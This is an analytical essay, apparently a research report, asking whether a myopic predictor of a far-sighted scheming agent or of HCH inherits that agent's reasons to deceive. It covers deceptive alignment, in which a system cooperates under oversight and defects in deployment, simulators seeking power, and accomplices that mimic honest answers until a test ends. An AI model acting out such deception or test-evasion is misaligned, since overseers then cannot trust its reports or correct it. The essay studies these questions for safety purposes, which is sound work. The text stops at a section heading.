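# Myopic simulators: does a predictor of a far-sighted agent inherit its reasons to deceive?

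## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A simulator, or predictor, is a system whose task is to output what some agent would do in a given situation. This agent, here called the simulated agent, may be a real person, a fictional character or an idealised reasoner that nobody has built. Suppose it is a scheming adviser who means to take over a firm. He writes to the firm's owner each month, and she will sign control over to him next spring if she still trusts him by then. The firm's reserves are running out. A predictor receives the true accounts and the adviser's letters so far, and has to predict what he would write next. It outputs "The reserves are sound." This is a correct prediction, because it is what the adviser would write.

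If the owner reads the sentence and believes it, she holds a false belief that serves the adviser's plan. But the adviser did not write the sentence, and he may not exist. The predictor produced it, though nothing in its task gives it a stake in the firm. If the reader is instead an auditor who asked for the prediction to learn how the adviser lies, the same sentence leaves her better informed. A false sentence is therefore not enough for deception. The more useful notion is a deceptive incentive, which is a reason to cause a false belief in someone because the belief serves one's own goal. The adviser has such an incentive, but it is less clear whether a system that predicts him accurately also acquires one.

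It is easy to see why the predictor might inherit the adviser's reasons to deceive. His lie makes sense only given what he plans to do next spring. To predict unfamiliar letters well, the predictor probably has to infer what he wants, what the owner already suspects and which statement will keep her trust until he can act, and so it has to represent his whole scheme in some form.

### Why short-sighted systems looked safer

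Deception usually means giving up reward now for more reward later. The adviser, for example, passes up small thefts this month because they would spoil the large one. Mark Xu's *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception in this way and models it with a button. An agent that presses the button earns 1 in the present episode (one self-contained run of a task) and loses 10 in the next. If γ is the weight the agent gives to the next episode's reward, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ. The agent therefore presses if γ is below one tenth, including when γ is 0, and holds back if γ is above one tenth. Holding back corresponds to deception in this model because the agent gives up a gain now to avoid a larger loss in the next episode.

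Researchers worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a trained system behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger reduced it to a small set of payoffs. An agent passes through some training stages, where an overseer sees what it does, and then some deployment stages, where no one does. If it defects in training, it earns 1 and the run ends, and if it defects in deployment, it earns 4. The agent in their version cannot tell which kind of stage it is in, but it still has an incentive to cooperate at first in the hope of defecting once the overseer has gone.

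Shimi and Hubinger want the agent in this problem to defect every time. An agent that defects at the first opportunity does so in training, where people can see the fault and correct it. Hubinger wrote in the comments under the post that the aim was to ensure that a system which would misbehave in deployment also misbehaves in training, not to get good behaviour from short-sightedness alone. On this view, a short-sighted system may have bad aims, but it has no reason to hide them in training so that it can act on them later.

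They proposed short-sightedness, or myopia, as an indirect way to rule out deception. Forbidding deception directly would require a definition of it, and a definition good enough to catch every trick would have to specify what people want in such detail that writing it would amount to solving most of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Even with a definition, deception can be harder to detect than to commit. In their example, a painting system that plagiarises can probably find an obscure picture to copy more easily than anyone can establish that it copied. Myopia is a broader property, meant to exclude deception along with some harmless behaviour. A myopic system, as they first describe it, does not plan ahead or think far into the consequences of its actions, and does the obvious best thing in the moment.

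Some deception is rewarded immediately, which limits the proposal. Its wording partly allows for this, since it claims only that non-obvious deception "usually" needs foresight. Xu mentions a system that cares only about its overseer's approval at this instant, and notes that it would still have an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry. A flattering falsehood would be an easier way to get that approval. So the hope was mainly that myopia would prevent deception aimed at a later reward, rather than lies that are rewarded immediately.

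### HCH, and why anyone would predict it

The decision theory in Shimi and Hubinger's title is "lonely" causal decision theory, under which an agent decides as if its action could not influence any other agent's decision or its own later ones. Such an agent is safe in some ways but nearly useless in others. They admit that it cannot even ask a human to open a door, because it assumes the request cannot affect what the human does. They therefore proposed using it for simulation, which requires no influence over anyone, and they most wanted it to simulate HCH.

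HCH (a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH") is an idealised process in which a human answers questions with the help of simulated copies of that human, who have the same help. For example, if someone asks whether a town should build a bridge, the human at the top might ask one copy of herself about the cost, another about traffic in thirty years, and another about the state of the riverbed. Each copy may split her own question and pass the pieces to further copies. The top human then reads her copies' answers and writes her own. HCH is attractive because every step is something a sensible person would do, while the whole process can take in far more than one person could.

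HCH is also far too large to run. If each human asks ten sub-questions and the process stops six levels below the top, one answer takes 1,111,111 simulated humans, and the ideal version has no depth limit. In the discussion of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger, posting as evhub (2021), addressed why one would imitate a trustworthy process instead of running it. He replied that the processes that might be both safe and powerful enough to be worth imitating are too inefficient to run directly. Predicting HCH's answers may take less computation than running it. Anyone who knows the formula can give the sum of the first thousand whole numbers without adding them one by one, and the hope is that a capable predictor could find comparable shortcuts to HCH's answers. A system also couldn't learn HCH by copying recorded examples, because nobody has any. Shimi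 preferred simulation to ordinary imitation learning because a simulator can model processes that no one has observed.

Whether HCH deserves this trust is a separate question, on which those involved disagreed. One commenter on the LCDT post feared that small errors in the learned model of a human would grow as the process repeatedly called itself. Another thought this would be manageable if the model accurately estimated its own uncertainty, because the uncertainty would then compound instead of the errors. Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be free of deception.

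No one disputes that HCH is far-sighted. The copy who considers traffic is thinking thirty years ahead, and the human at the top recommends a bridge because of what it will bring about. This report calls an agent non-myopic if it chooses actions for their later consequences. HCH and the scheming adviser are both non-myopic agents, and the plan was to have a myopic system predict HCH.

### What "myopic" can mean

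Whether that plan makes sense depends on what "myopic" means. The 2023 essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three properties the word can refer to.

The essay calls a system cognitively myopic if it does not think about the future at all. An example is a program that predicts a chess player's next move by looking up the move players have most often made in the same position. It never considers the opponent's reply, and it fails when the position is new. To predict a strong player's move in a new position, a system will probably have to reason several moves ahead, as the player does. Cognitive myopia thus limits how well a system can predict far-sighted agents, and a good predictor of them is unlikely to have it.

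Alternatively, a system may think about the future but place no value on it. Xu's button-presser at γ = 0 can predict that it will lose 10 in the next episode, and it presses anyway. For a predictor, this value myopia means giving weight only to the accuracy of the present prediction. Xu gives the example of a system that imitates a human who first proposes a plan and then carries it out. A simple plan would make the second stage easier to imitate, but a value-myopic imitator would not propose one for that reason.

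A system has the third property, consequence-blindness, if it chooses its outputs without regard to their effects on the world. For example, when a predictor fills in a missing word in a letter from 1950, its output can't affect which word the writer chose. A consequence-blind predictor treats every question this way, including what the adviser would write when the owner is about to read the answer and act on it.

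A system can have one of these properties without the others. The approval-seeker that would tamper with the overseer's brain has value myopia, because only this instant counts, but it is not consequence-blind, since it would tamper in order to influence the overseer. A consequence-blind predictor of chess moves may still look twenty moves ahead. Consequence-blindness seems to matter most for deception, because a system with an incentive to deceive must at least take into account that its words will produce a belief, and a consequence-blind system does not take this into account when it chooses them.

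Shimi and Hubinger considered one more candidate, a fixed limit on how far ahead a system may plan, but were dissatisfied with it. The system may be too stupid to be useful if the limit is short and may deceive if it is long, and they had no idea how to find the right value.

The terms so far describe finished systems, but training can also be short-sighted, and short-sighted training can produce a far-sighted system. Suppose a training process scores each prediction immediately and on its own, ignoring what follows. It could produce a system that aims only to match the next sentence. It could also produce a system with a goal years ahead, which matches the next sentence because poor predictions would lead the training process to change it. Both systems would earn the same score. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes this reservation about its own analysis. Xu also distinguishes myopic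 training from myopic cognition, but concedes that nobody had yet defined myopic cognition precisely. Shimi and Hubinger also cite work by Krueger and colleagues, who showed that a short-term incentive with no weight on the future does not completely remove the incentive for far-sighted behaviour.

Observing the finished system does not settle whether it is myopic either. An agent that leaves Xu's button alone may be patient, or it may have the myopic goal of not pressing buttons. Xu notes that some myopic goal fits any sequence of actions, so knowing that a system is myopic can never guarantee safety by itself. He thinks such contrived goals are unlikely to matter in practice, because "do well in training" seems more complicated for a system to acquire than most of the objectives people would train it on. This is a reasonable but unproven guess about how training works.

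### The objection

The rest of this inquiry concerns an objection that a reader raised in the comments under the August 2021 LCDT post. The commenter quoted the authors' opening description of myopia, which says that a myopic system does not plan ahead, and pointed out that it did not fit their later use of the word, when they wrote of a myopic imitator of HCH, or even of Hubinger himself. The commenter argued that because HCH and Hubinger both think about the long term, anything that imitates them well has to consider the long-term results of "its actions" too.

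The commenter is right if myopia means what the quoted description says. That description is of cognitive myopia, which a good imitator of a far-sighted person does not have. Another reader found the word misleading because an agent following the new theory still plans for its future impact on everything except other agents. Shimi offered "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" as substitutes, but the reader was not much happier with those. When a critic pressed a similar point, Hubinger replied that the critic was welcome to call an imitator of HCH non-myopic, but that he was using the word in a different sense. The dispute is therefore partly about vocabulary.

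The change of vocabulary leaves a harder problem, which is that the commenter's phrase "its actions" can refer to the actions of the person simulated or to those of the simulator. The two are easy to confuse because the simulator's output copies the person's action. When the simulator works out that "The reserves are sound" will keep the owner's trust until spring, it is reasoning about a consequence of the adviser's sentence, but it is also about to output that sentence itself, perhaps to the owner. Shimi replied that such reasoning is only a means to the simulator's task and does not make the adviser's goal the simulator's own. If he is right, a system can contain a complete plan for deception without having a reason to deceive anyone.

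## The simulator's action and the simulated agent's action

Shimi's reply depends on keeping the adviser's action, which is to write the letter, apart from the simulator's, which is to output the same words as a prediction. As a list of premises, the reply looks like this:

1. The simulator's score depends only on whether its output matches the action that the simulated agent would take.
2. Nothing that the output causes can change whether it matches.
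3. When the simulator reasons about distant consequences, it does so only as a means to a match.
4. A system has a reason to deceive someone only if it stands to gain from that person's false belief.

The conclusion is that the simulator has no reason to deceive. This concerns its reasons only, and it takes a fifth premise to say anything about its outputs:

5. If the simulator's prediction is also faithful, meaning that its outputs have the same distribution as the simulated agent's own actions, then its output is deceptive only where the simulated agent would deceive.

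If the owner believes the sentence, her belief is an effect of the output, so by premise 2 it cannot change whether the output matches what the adviser would write. By premise 1, a match is all the simulator can gain. It therefore gains nothing from her belief, and by premise 4 it has no reason to make her believe the sentence. Premise 3 is not needed for this inference, but it supports premise 1 by answering the suspicion that a system that works through the adviser's scheme in detail will end up with the scheme as a second goal.

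The "score" in premise 1 is what the finished system aims at. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* states that the utilities in its diagrams are internal to the agent and are not training rewards. Training for accurate predictions may produce a system with some other goal. In the evhub discussion, Hubinger called this the probable result when all we know about a system is that it behaves like the person it was meant to imitate, and he thought such a system was probably not safe even to train.

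Premise 2 is false when a prediction can influence what it predicts, as a published forecast of a bank run can. It is also doubtful for a system that cannot tell whether it is in training, or that reasons about other copies of itself. Against premise 3, the commenter TekhneMakre argued in the evhub discussion that a system which reasons with an understanding of far-reaching consequences will, by strong default, pursue some of them. Premise 4 depends on a definition that not everyone who studies deceptive systems shares. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points to a definition of lying for language models that leaves out intention.

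Premise 5 applies only to a faithful copy, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would have one in time. He thought the imitated Bobs would be imperfect and would kill people if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. A commenter called dxu, trying to speak for Yudkowsky, argued that a copy good enough to be useful will copy any deception as well. dxu reasoned that deception comes out of the same far-sighted planning that made the original worth copying, so a copy that misses the deception has probably missed the planning too. Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceiver produces deception, and answered that one should imitate something that would not deceive.

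Joe Collman, commenting under the LCDT post, thought this moved most of the problem into the simulation without solving it. He could not see why an honest thing to simulate should be easier to find than an honest agent. His objection doesn't refute the argument about the simulator's reasons, but it limits how useful the conclusion is. Even if the argument succeeds and the simulator adds no deception of its own, avoiding deception still depends on whom we choose to simulate.

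### Two objectives

The difference between the two actions is easier to see in symbols. Let U(o) be the value the adviser places on outcome o, and let P(o | a) be the probability of that outcome if he takes action a. Let A be the action he would actually take.

The adviser chooses the action a that maximises Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The simulator chooses the output x that maximises P(A = x).

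Only the adviser's formula includes outcomes, but the simulator can hardly work out P(A = x) without considering them. If the adviser always takes the action with the highest expected value, then P(A = x) is 1 for that action and 0 for every other, and the simulator has to solve the adviser's problem to find out which action it is. The adviser's whole calculation therefore becomes a step in the simulator's. That step uses the adviser's values and the results of his letter, while the simulator's own formula has no term for the results of x.

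*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by what they value, using a Cartesian boundary between an agent and its environment. Observations cross the boundary into the agent, and actions cross it into the environment. A system that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible values states of the environment. An agent could instead value its own internal states, like a meditator who wants only inner peace, or its observations, like a game-playing system that values the sight of a high score. An agent may also value its own actions, like "twitch-bot", which wants only to twitch. A simulator resembles twitch-bot in that it values an action, but which action it values depends on the question it has received. The post puts question-answering systems in a mixed class of agents that value combinations of an internal state and an action.

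Hubinger uses the same boundary in the evhub discussion to describe safe imitators, whose objective is "exclusively about their action through a Cartesian boundary" and has no term for what the action does to the world. Such a system may still change the world a great deal. If it imitates HCH, and HCH would answer with the design of a bridge, it outputs that design too, but its objective doesn't depend on whether anybody builds the bridge. He was more exact in the LCDT discussion, where he described a system that follows LCDT and imitates HCH. The only quantity in its objective that it can affect without going through other agents is the difference between its own next action and HCH's.

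Yudkowsky asked why a boundary would stop such a system from acquiring more computing power to simulate better. Hubinger conceded that the boundary alone would not. The restraint comes from an objective specified over actions. The adviser would not write to the owner asking for faster processors, so a simulator that output that request would fail to match him. Hubinger also cited a proof by the researcher Alex Turner that the usual drift towards instrumental goals such as gaining power disappears when an objective is about histories of actions and observations rather than states of the world. Hubinger did not claim that this was enough. A designer must still make sure that the system does not change itself into a different sort of agent, or create other agents that do plan ahead, and he offered LCDT as evidence that a design can meet these conditions.

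A weakness of this account is that the boundary exists only in a model. As *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* notes, an agent is in reality made of the same stuff as its environment. If a system came to think of itself as the entire universe, an objective about its own decisions would become an objective about the state of the world, and the protection would be lost. Hubinger calls a boundary robust if the system keeps essentially the same concept of its actions and observations whatever further truths it learns. He thought a good enough model of the world would provide such a boundary with moderate drawbacks.

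Even in present-day systems, it is not obvious where to draw the system's boundary. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as a learned core joined by a symbolic interface to an engineered runtime, the surrounding software that turns text into operations. The system's action is a piece of text if the boundary encloses only the core, but it may be a payment or a deleted file if the boundary also encloses the runtime. An objective "about one's own action" therefore leaves out more of the world under the narrower boundary.

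A simulator still has a goal, which is about its own output. Shimi denied only that it has the adviser's goal. The simulator may pursue its own goal very capably. Hubinger, for example, expected an imitator of HCH to manage its own thinking time and to search hard for the closest match. A goal about output can also cause problems of its own. The LCDT post describes an ordinary causal reasoner that imitates HCH and can alter its own workings. Because its goal is to match HCH, it would change its internal model of HCH into one that always picks the same action if it could, since that model is easier to match. This choice would change the thing the system has to predict, which violates premise 2.

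### Whose goal drives an output

Suppose the adviser values the result of an honest report at 2 and the result of a false one at 5. The simulator computes both numbers, predicts that the adviser would send the false report, and outputs it. An accomplice, a system with its own stake in the takeover, might output the same text. To tell the two systems apart, one has to vary the stakes and see which changes affect the output.

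Let the accomplice earn 3 if the owner is taken in and 1 if she is not, whatever happens to the adviser.

| Change to the example | Simulator's output | Accomplice's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | False report | False report |
| The adviser now values the result of honesty at 6 | Honest report | False report |
| The adviser's values stay at 2 and 5, but the system loses 4 if it outputs the false report | False report | Honest report |

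The simulator's output changes with the adviser's payoffs but not with the simulator's own, whereas the accomplice's output changes with the accomplice's own payoffs but not with the adviser's. We can therefore test whose goal drives an output by checking whose payoffs it responds to. By this test, the simulator's false report serves the adviser's goal, although the simulator produced it.

The test requires care because a simulator can look as though it fears discovery. Suppose the false report is worth 5 to the adviser if the owner believes it and nothing if she sees through it, which happens with probability p. Its expected value is 5(1 − p), which exceeds the honest report's value of 2 only when p is below 0.6. Once the owner is suspicious enough to push p above 0.6, the simulator's output switches from the false report to the honest one. But this switch depends on how suspicious the reader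 of the adviser's letter would be. If the letter would go to a trusting owner while the simulator's output goes to an auditor who recognises every lie, the simulator still outputs the false report. The test must therefore vary the effects of the output while holding fixed the effects the letter would have.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give a formal basis for this kind of test. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently, and they say that such adaptation can serve as a test for goal-directed influence. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips on ice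 and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the chance that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this will choose left.

They also separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it uses as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The same test applies to premise 3. Suppose the simulator learned that every output would earn the same score. It would stop responding to the adviser's payoffs if it had used his scheme only as a means to a match, but it would keep favouring the lie if it had adopted the scheme as a goal.

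This definition of agency is still used in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which requires, among other things, that a system represent how actions lead to outcomes and adapt when that relationship changes. A simulator of the adviser represents in detail what his letters lead to. It adapts when the effects of his letters change, but not when only the effects of its own text change. It is fully an agent with respect to matching the adviser, since it would output something else if the scoring began to reward mismatches.

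In the simplest version of Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were certain to cause the same outcome. Suppose an honest report were certain to leave the owner just as convinced that the reserves are sound. The adviser would then find honesty as good as lying, so he intends her false belief. For the simulator, the honest report would still be the wrong answer, whatever the owner ended up believing. The simulator intends to match the adviser's report, and the owner's belief is a side effect. Ward and colleagues' example of a side effect is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys someone else's car in the fire.

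Calling the belief a side effect does not settle who is to blame for it. The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also includes the almost certain side effects of what an agent directly intends. By that broader standard, the simulator intends the owner's false belief if it can foresee that she will read its output and believe it. But it still has no reason to want the belief, which is all the argument in the five premises requires.

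The test has limits when run on a real system. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning are similar, because their behaviour is fixed once training ends. A fixed simulator might ignore the consequences of its outputs only because it can no longer adapt to them. The remedy is to count the training process as part of the system, by retraining the simulator with different consequences and checking whether its outputs change.

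As with Xu's button, the same behaviour in this test can fit more than one goal. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* proposes choosing the simpler description of the agent, which is sensible but gives no guarantee. An accomplice that recognised the test could also answer as the simulator would until the test was over. Varying the stakes clarifies what it means for an output to serve the adviser's goal, but it is less reliable for finding out whether a particular system has a goal of its own.

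### The most likely action and a sample

Premise 1 refers to a match and premise 5 to a faithful prediction, and these can require different outputs. The imitation problem in the LCDT post is the simplest case. A human chooses action a with probability 1/4 and action b with probability 3/4. The system also chooses an action, and earns 1 if it matches the human's and 0 otherwise. Shimi and Hubinger want the system to always choose b, because this has the highest expected utility.

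If the system chooses *a* with probability q, its chance of a match is q/4 + 3(1 − q)/4, which simplifies to 3/4 − q/2. This is highest, at 3/4, when q is 0. A system that samples from its prediction chooses *a* with probability 1/4, as the human does, but it matches only 5/8 of the time and so receives less reward than a system that never chooses *a*.

Suppose the two actions are a lie and an honest report. An adviser lies in 25% of his letters, and later, as the firm declines, in 51% of them. The simulator cannot predict which letters will contain the lies. If it samples, it lies in about 25 letters out of 100 at first and about 51 later. If it maximises matches, it never lies at first and always lies later. At the later stage, always lying earns an average of 51 matches in 100 and always being honest earns 49, so a difference of two expected matches determines whether a match-maximising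 simulator always lies or never lies. If the simulator could detect what makes the adviser lie in a particular letter, its probabilities would move towards 0 or 1 and the two rules would give nearly the same output.

If a simulator has to match the adviser's exact wording, it can output a lie every time even when the adviser lies less than half the time. Suppose the adviser is honest 75% of the time, with ten equally likely phrasings for his honest letter and only one for his lie. Each honest letter then has a probability of 7.5%, and the lie has a probability of 25%, so a simulator that maximises exact matches will always output the lie.

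So a simulator can fully satisfy premise 1 without being faithful. It has no reason to deceive in these examples, since it would output honest letters if those matched more often. But it may lie far more or far less often than the adviser does. This mismatch could help someone imitating HCH, because a rule that always picks the most likely answer drops occasional mistakes, but it makes the simulator useless to the auditor who wants to know how often the adviser lies.

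A different score can restore faithfulness. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes several imitators of HCH, called HCH-bots, two of which differ in this way. One is scored on the logarithm of the probability that HCH would take the action the bot chose, so it does best by choosing HCH's most likely action. The other is scored on its whole decision rule, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between HCH's distribution over actions and the bot's, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (The post prints both formulas with the sign of a loss, so the sign must be reversed for a bot that maximises.) Under the KL score, a simulator of the adviser who lies a quarter of the time does best by also lying a quarter of the time.

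According to a footnote in the post, this score gives only a small penalty to a bot that rarely does something HCH would never do. If an agent is always honest and its simulator lies in 1% of its outputs, the divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, yet the simulator tells about ten lies over a thousand letters. If instead the agent lies 1% of the time and the simulator never does, the divergence is infinite, because the simulator gives zero probability to something that happens. Training on this score would therefore push a simulator hard to include an agent's rare lies, but only weakly to remove lies the agent would not tell.

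## When a simulator's outputs are deceptive

A simulator that has no reason to deceive can still output a lie, and the owner who reads it may lose her firm as a result. To judge whether anyone has deceived her, we need to define deception and decide whether to apply the definition to the simulator, the adviser it simulates, or the whole system that gives her the letter.

### Who deceives the owner

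Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. They restate it for structural causal games, which are diagrams of the causal links among chance events and each agent's decisions and payoffs. With these diagrams, they can ask what an agent would have done if something had been different, and so define belief and intention by behaviour without first settling whether a machine has a mind.

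In their sense, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the statement was false. An agent intends an effect if it would have decided differently had the effect already been in place. This definition of intention is similar to the one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. S deceives T about a statement if the statement is false, T believes it, S does not, and S intends to bring about T's decision.

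Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target then decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or for leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In one equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

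In this equilibrium, a weak signaller gets 2 by defending, while retreating would provoke an attack and get it 1. If the target were never going to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent an attack. The target acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked a signaller it knew to be weak, so in the behavioural sense it believes the signaller is strong. The signaller does not share this belief, since it defends whatever its type, so when it is weak it deceives the target.

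The definition excludes some innocent ways of misleading people. If a submarine crew honestly reports the position of a minefield and noise garbles the message, they have not deceived the crew that receives it, because they did not intend to cause a false belief. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time but mistakenly calls an out ball in does not deceive the player either, because the umpire believes the call.

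Suppose the owner reads "The reserves are sound" and acts on it. Her belief is false in every version of the case, so deception depends on whether the source of the letter meant to steer her decision and whether it believed the sentence. A real adviser deceives her. He meant to steer her decision, because he would have written something else if she had already signed, and he did not believe the sentence, because he would have written it whatever the state of the reserves.

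The simulator does not believe the sentence either, since its output depends on what the adviser would write, not on what the accounts show. But her belief and her decision are only side effects of that output, so the simulator does not deceive her by this definition. An adviser who is only simulated cannot deceive her either, because he deceives only the owner in the imagined scene.

Something seems to have deceived the owner. Suppose a program posts each predicted letter to her, adds her reply to the simulator's input, and asks for the adviser's next letter. If she replies that she has already signed, the adviser would stop reassuring her and start moving money, so the program's next letter does the same. The whole system adjusts its letters to her decisions as a real adviser would, so by the behavioural definition it intends to influence those decisions.

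| Source of the letter | Aims at the owner's decision | Believes the sentence | Deceives her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real adviser | Yes | No | Yes |
| The simulator alone | No | No | No |
| The running system that sends letters and takes in replies | Yes | No | Yes |

A system can thus deceive people even when the component that chooses its words has no reason to, just as a typist with no stake in the matter can type an organisation's fraudulent letter. We reach different verdicts on the simulator and the running system because, in the loop, the owner who reads the output is the one the adviser is trying to fool. We told the simulator from an accomplice by varying the effects the letter would have separately from the effects the output does have, and in the loop that is no longer possible.

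Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not reveal beliefs and intentions, and that deception may be measured less precisely when belief is treated as all or nothing than on a continuous scale. In the war game, for example, the target counts as believing that the signaller is strong, although its information makes this only 90% likely.

### Role-play, lies and honest mistakes

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion about the simulator with a different argument. They compare dialogue agents built on base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, to performers in improvised theatre. In their account, such an agent has no literal beliefs or intentions, so it can neither lie nor make a mistake in good faith, but it can play a character who does either. They deny that there is a schemer behind the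 characters using them for its own ends. They also deny that the simulator has any goals at all, which goes further than Shimi and Hubinger, whose simulator at least aims to match.

On this account, a lie still differs from an honest mistake. Shanahan and colleagues imagine an agent whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and which names France, the 2018 winner, as the reigning champion. It is playing a helpful and knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, who would say France. An agent playing a dishonest car dealer also says false things, but it does so because the character would lie.

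Suppose instead that the adviser has misread a column and sincerely thinks the reserves are sound. A simulator that has the true accounts and can detect his error will still output "The reserves are sound", because that is what he would write. The adviser, like the umpire, now deceives no one, but the simulator is still predicting his words, as it was before.

Shanahan and colleagues propose behavioural tests for the difference. If someone regenerates an agent's answers many times, they will vary widely if the agent is making things up, but little if it is playing an honest but misinformed character. A deceptive character's answers may also vary little, but they should change with the listener. Suppose one buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dishonest dealer must lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage,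 so someone who plays both buyers in turn can catch him. The adviser who misread the column would tell the owner and the auditor the same thing, while the liar would be more careful with the auditor.

Changing the listener also changes the simulator's input, which complicates the dealer test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A tester who introduces herself as an auditor may therefore cause the simulator to produce a more careful character rather than expose one that was already lying. The test works best if the tester has independent reason to think that the character stays the same.

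The running system is also hard to classify when it predicts an honest mistake. It holds the true accounts, but it sends the owner the false sentence that the mistaken adviser would send to guide her decision. The system meets every condition for deceiving her if we count the accounts as something it knows, even though the adviser is not lying, but it doesn't if we count only what the adviser knows. The behavioural definition gives no rule for choosing whose knowledge to count.

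A predicted lie misleads the owner whether or not the simulator had a motive, and so does a predicted mistake. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, and write that a user whom an agent had tricked into sending real money would find "little consolation" in learning that it was only playing a role. *AI Deception* (2023) goes further and argues that role-play does little to change the basic dynamics of deception. Its survey collects cases in which AI systems systematically lead people to false beliefs, even where nobody fully understands the cause. Judging systems by the false beliefs they produce is sensible for someone who wants to protect users, but it cannot establish whether the simulator has its own reason to mislead. A simulator with no motive and one deliberately helping the agent deceive could produce the same pattern of false beliefs.

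*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) keeps the role-play view for simple conversational agents but argues that, when agents can consult the outside world, it is more legitimate to speak literally of their beliefs and, to a degree, their goals and intentions. This fits the contrast between the simulator and the running system. Pointing out that a system's words began as a prediction becomes less useful the more the system checks their effects and adjusts what it says next.

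### When the simulated agent would deceive

The clearest case of a faithful simulator producing deceptive outputs is when the agent it predicts would deceive. In the evhub discussion, dxu concluded from this that a full imitation is no safer than the original, and compared Hubinger's proposal to a perpetual motion machine with extra gears, which make the impossible step harder to find but do not remove it.

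Hubinger's answer is to imitate something that would not deceive. If the original never deceives, there is no deception to filter out. dxu had assumed that Hubinger needed a filter to keep useful strategies and remove deceptive ones, and had argued that such a filter would be as complex as the whole alignment problem.

dxu then revised the objection. If the original must already be safe, imitation seems to buy efficiency, and it is unclear what myopia adds. dxu also doubted that a process both powerful and free of deception would be easy to find. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, offered an answer to the question about myopia. The trusted process, he suggested, is an idea and not a trained model. To get a trained model, someone has to run an actual training process on actual computers, and the model may come to care about that process. Myopic imitation is meant to get from the idea to the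 model without adding this new danger. Byrnes said that he was only probing his understanding of Hubinger, but his answer explains how myopia could be useful even though it does nothing to improve the agent being imitated.

Edouard Harris restated the dispute as a thought experiment. Suppose we trust a man called Bob. If we could run a copy of his brain at a million times normal speed, then in one year he would have a million years to work out how to make the world safe from AI. We cannot copy his brain, so we train a model on his behaviour and speed that up instead. In Harris's reading, myopia is a "hack" that stops the copying process from introducing deception of its own. The copied Bob is still a planner who pursues consequences, with all the risks that brings. The scheme speeds up a system that is trustworthy but too weak, in the hope that it stays trustworthy.

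Harris thought Yudkowsky was objecting that nobody can find a Bob who deserves so much trust. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that his main worry was that the copy would be imperfect. Harris then rephrased the objection as saying that the greatest risk is an inaccurate copy, even if the errors are random and not hostile. Yudkowsky called this closer. He added that sufficiently complicated uses would break even a faithful simulation of Bob, because they would break the real Bob. A man who is honest over a normal working life has never shown what he would do after a million years of thinking about one problem. We therefore have reason to trust the agent only in situations somewhat like those in which he earned that trust.

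HCH also takes its human beyond those situations. Each copy works inside a hierarchy that no one has ever lived in, though none has to think for a million years. The commenter johnswentworth thought that an AI that correctly imitated humans doing ordinary alignment research would be about as safe as those humans, but he expected HCH to do much worse than them on both safety and capability. A commenter under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* wondered whether the simulated humans might realise where they are and take revenge on whoever put them there.

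The size of HCH also makes its honesty hard to establish. In the version with 1,111,111 simulated humans, if each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading on purpose, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. This needn't ruin the final answer, because the human above can ask several copies the same question and compare their answers. But since they are all copies of one person, a question that tempts one to mislead may tempt them all in the same way, and their answers would then agree perfectly.

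Shimi, too, had doubts about HCH's honesty, and the post he and Hubinger wrote cites Joe Collman's worry that a deceptive HCH could be hard to tell from an honest one. Hubinger tended to think that HCH was not dangerous but probably not capable enough. In that case, he would give the myopic system a stronger objective, such as finding the hypothesis with the highest product of HCH's prior probability and fit to the data. He thought this objective was still safe for a myopic system to pursue. But the output would then be the result of a search over hypotheses rather than something HCH would say, so HCH's honesty gives less assurance about it.

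HCH therefore seems a reasonable candidate, but it has not been shown to be safe. The case for it depends on one human's character and on the hope that this character would persist across a million copies, which nobody can check by running HCH.

### When the simulator is unsure whom it is predicting

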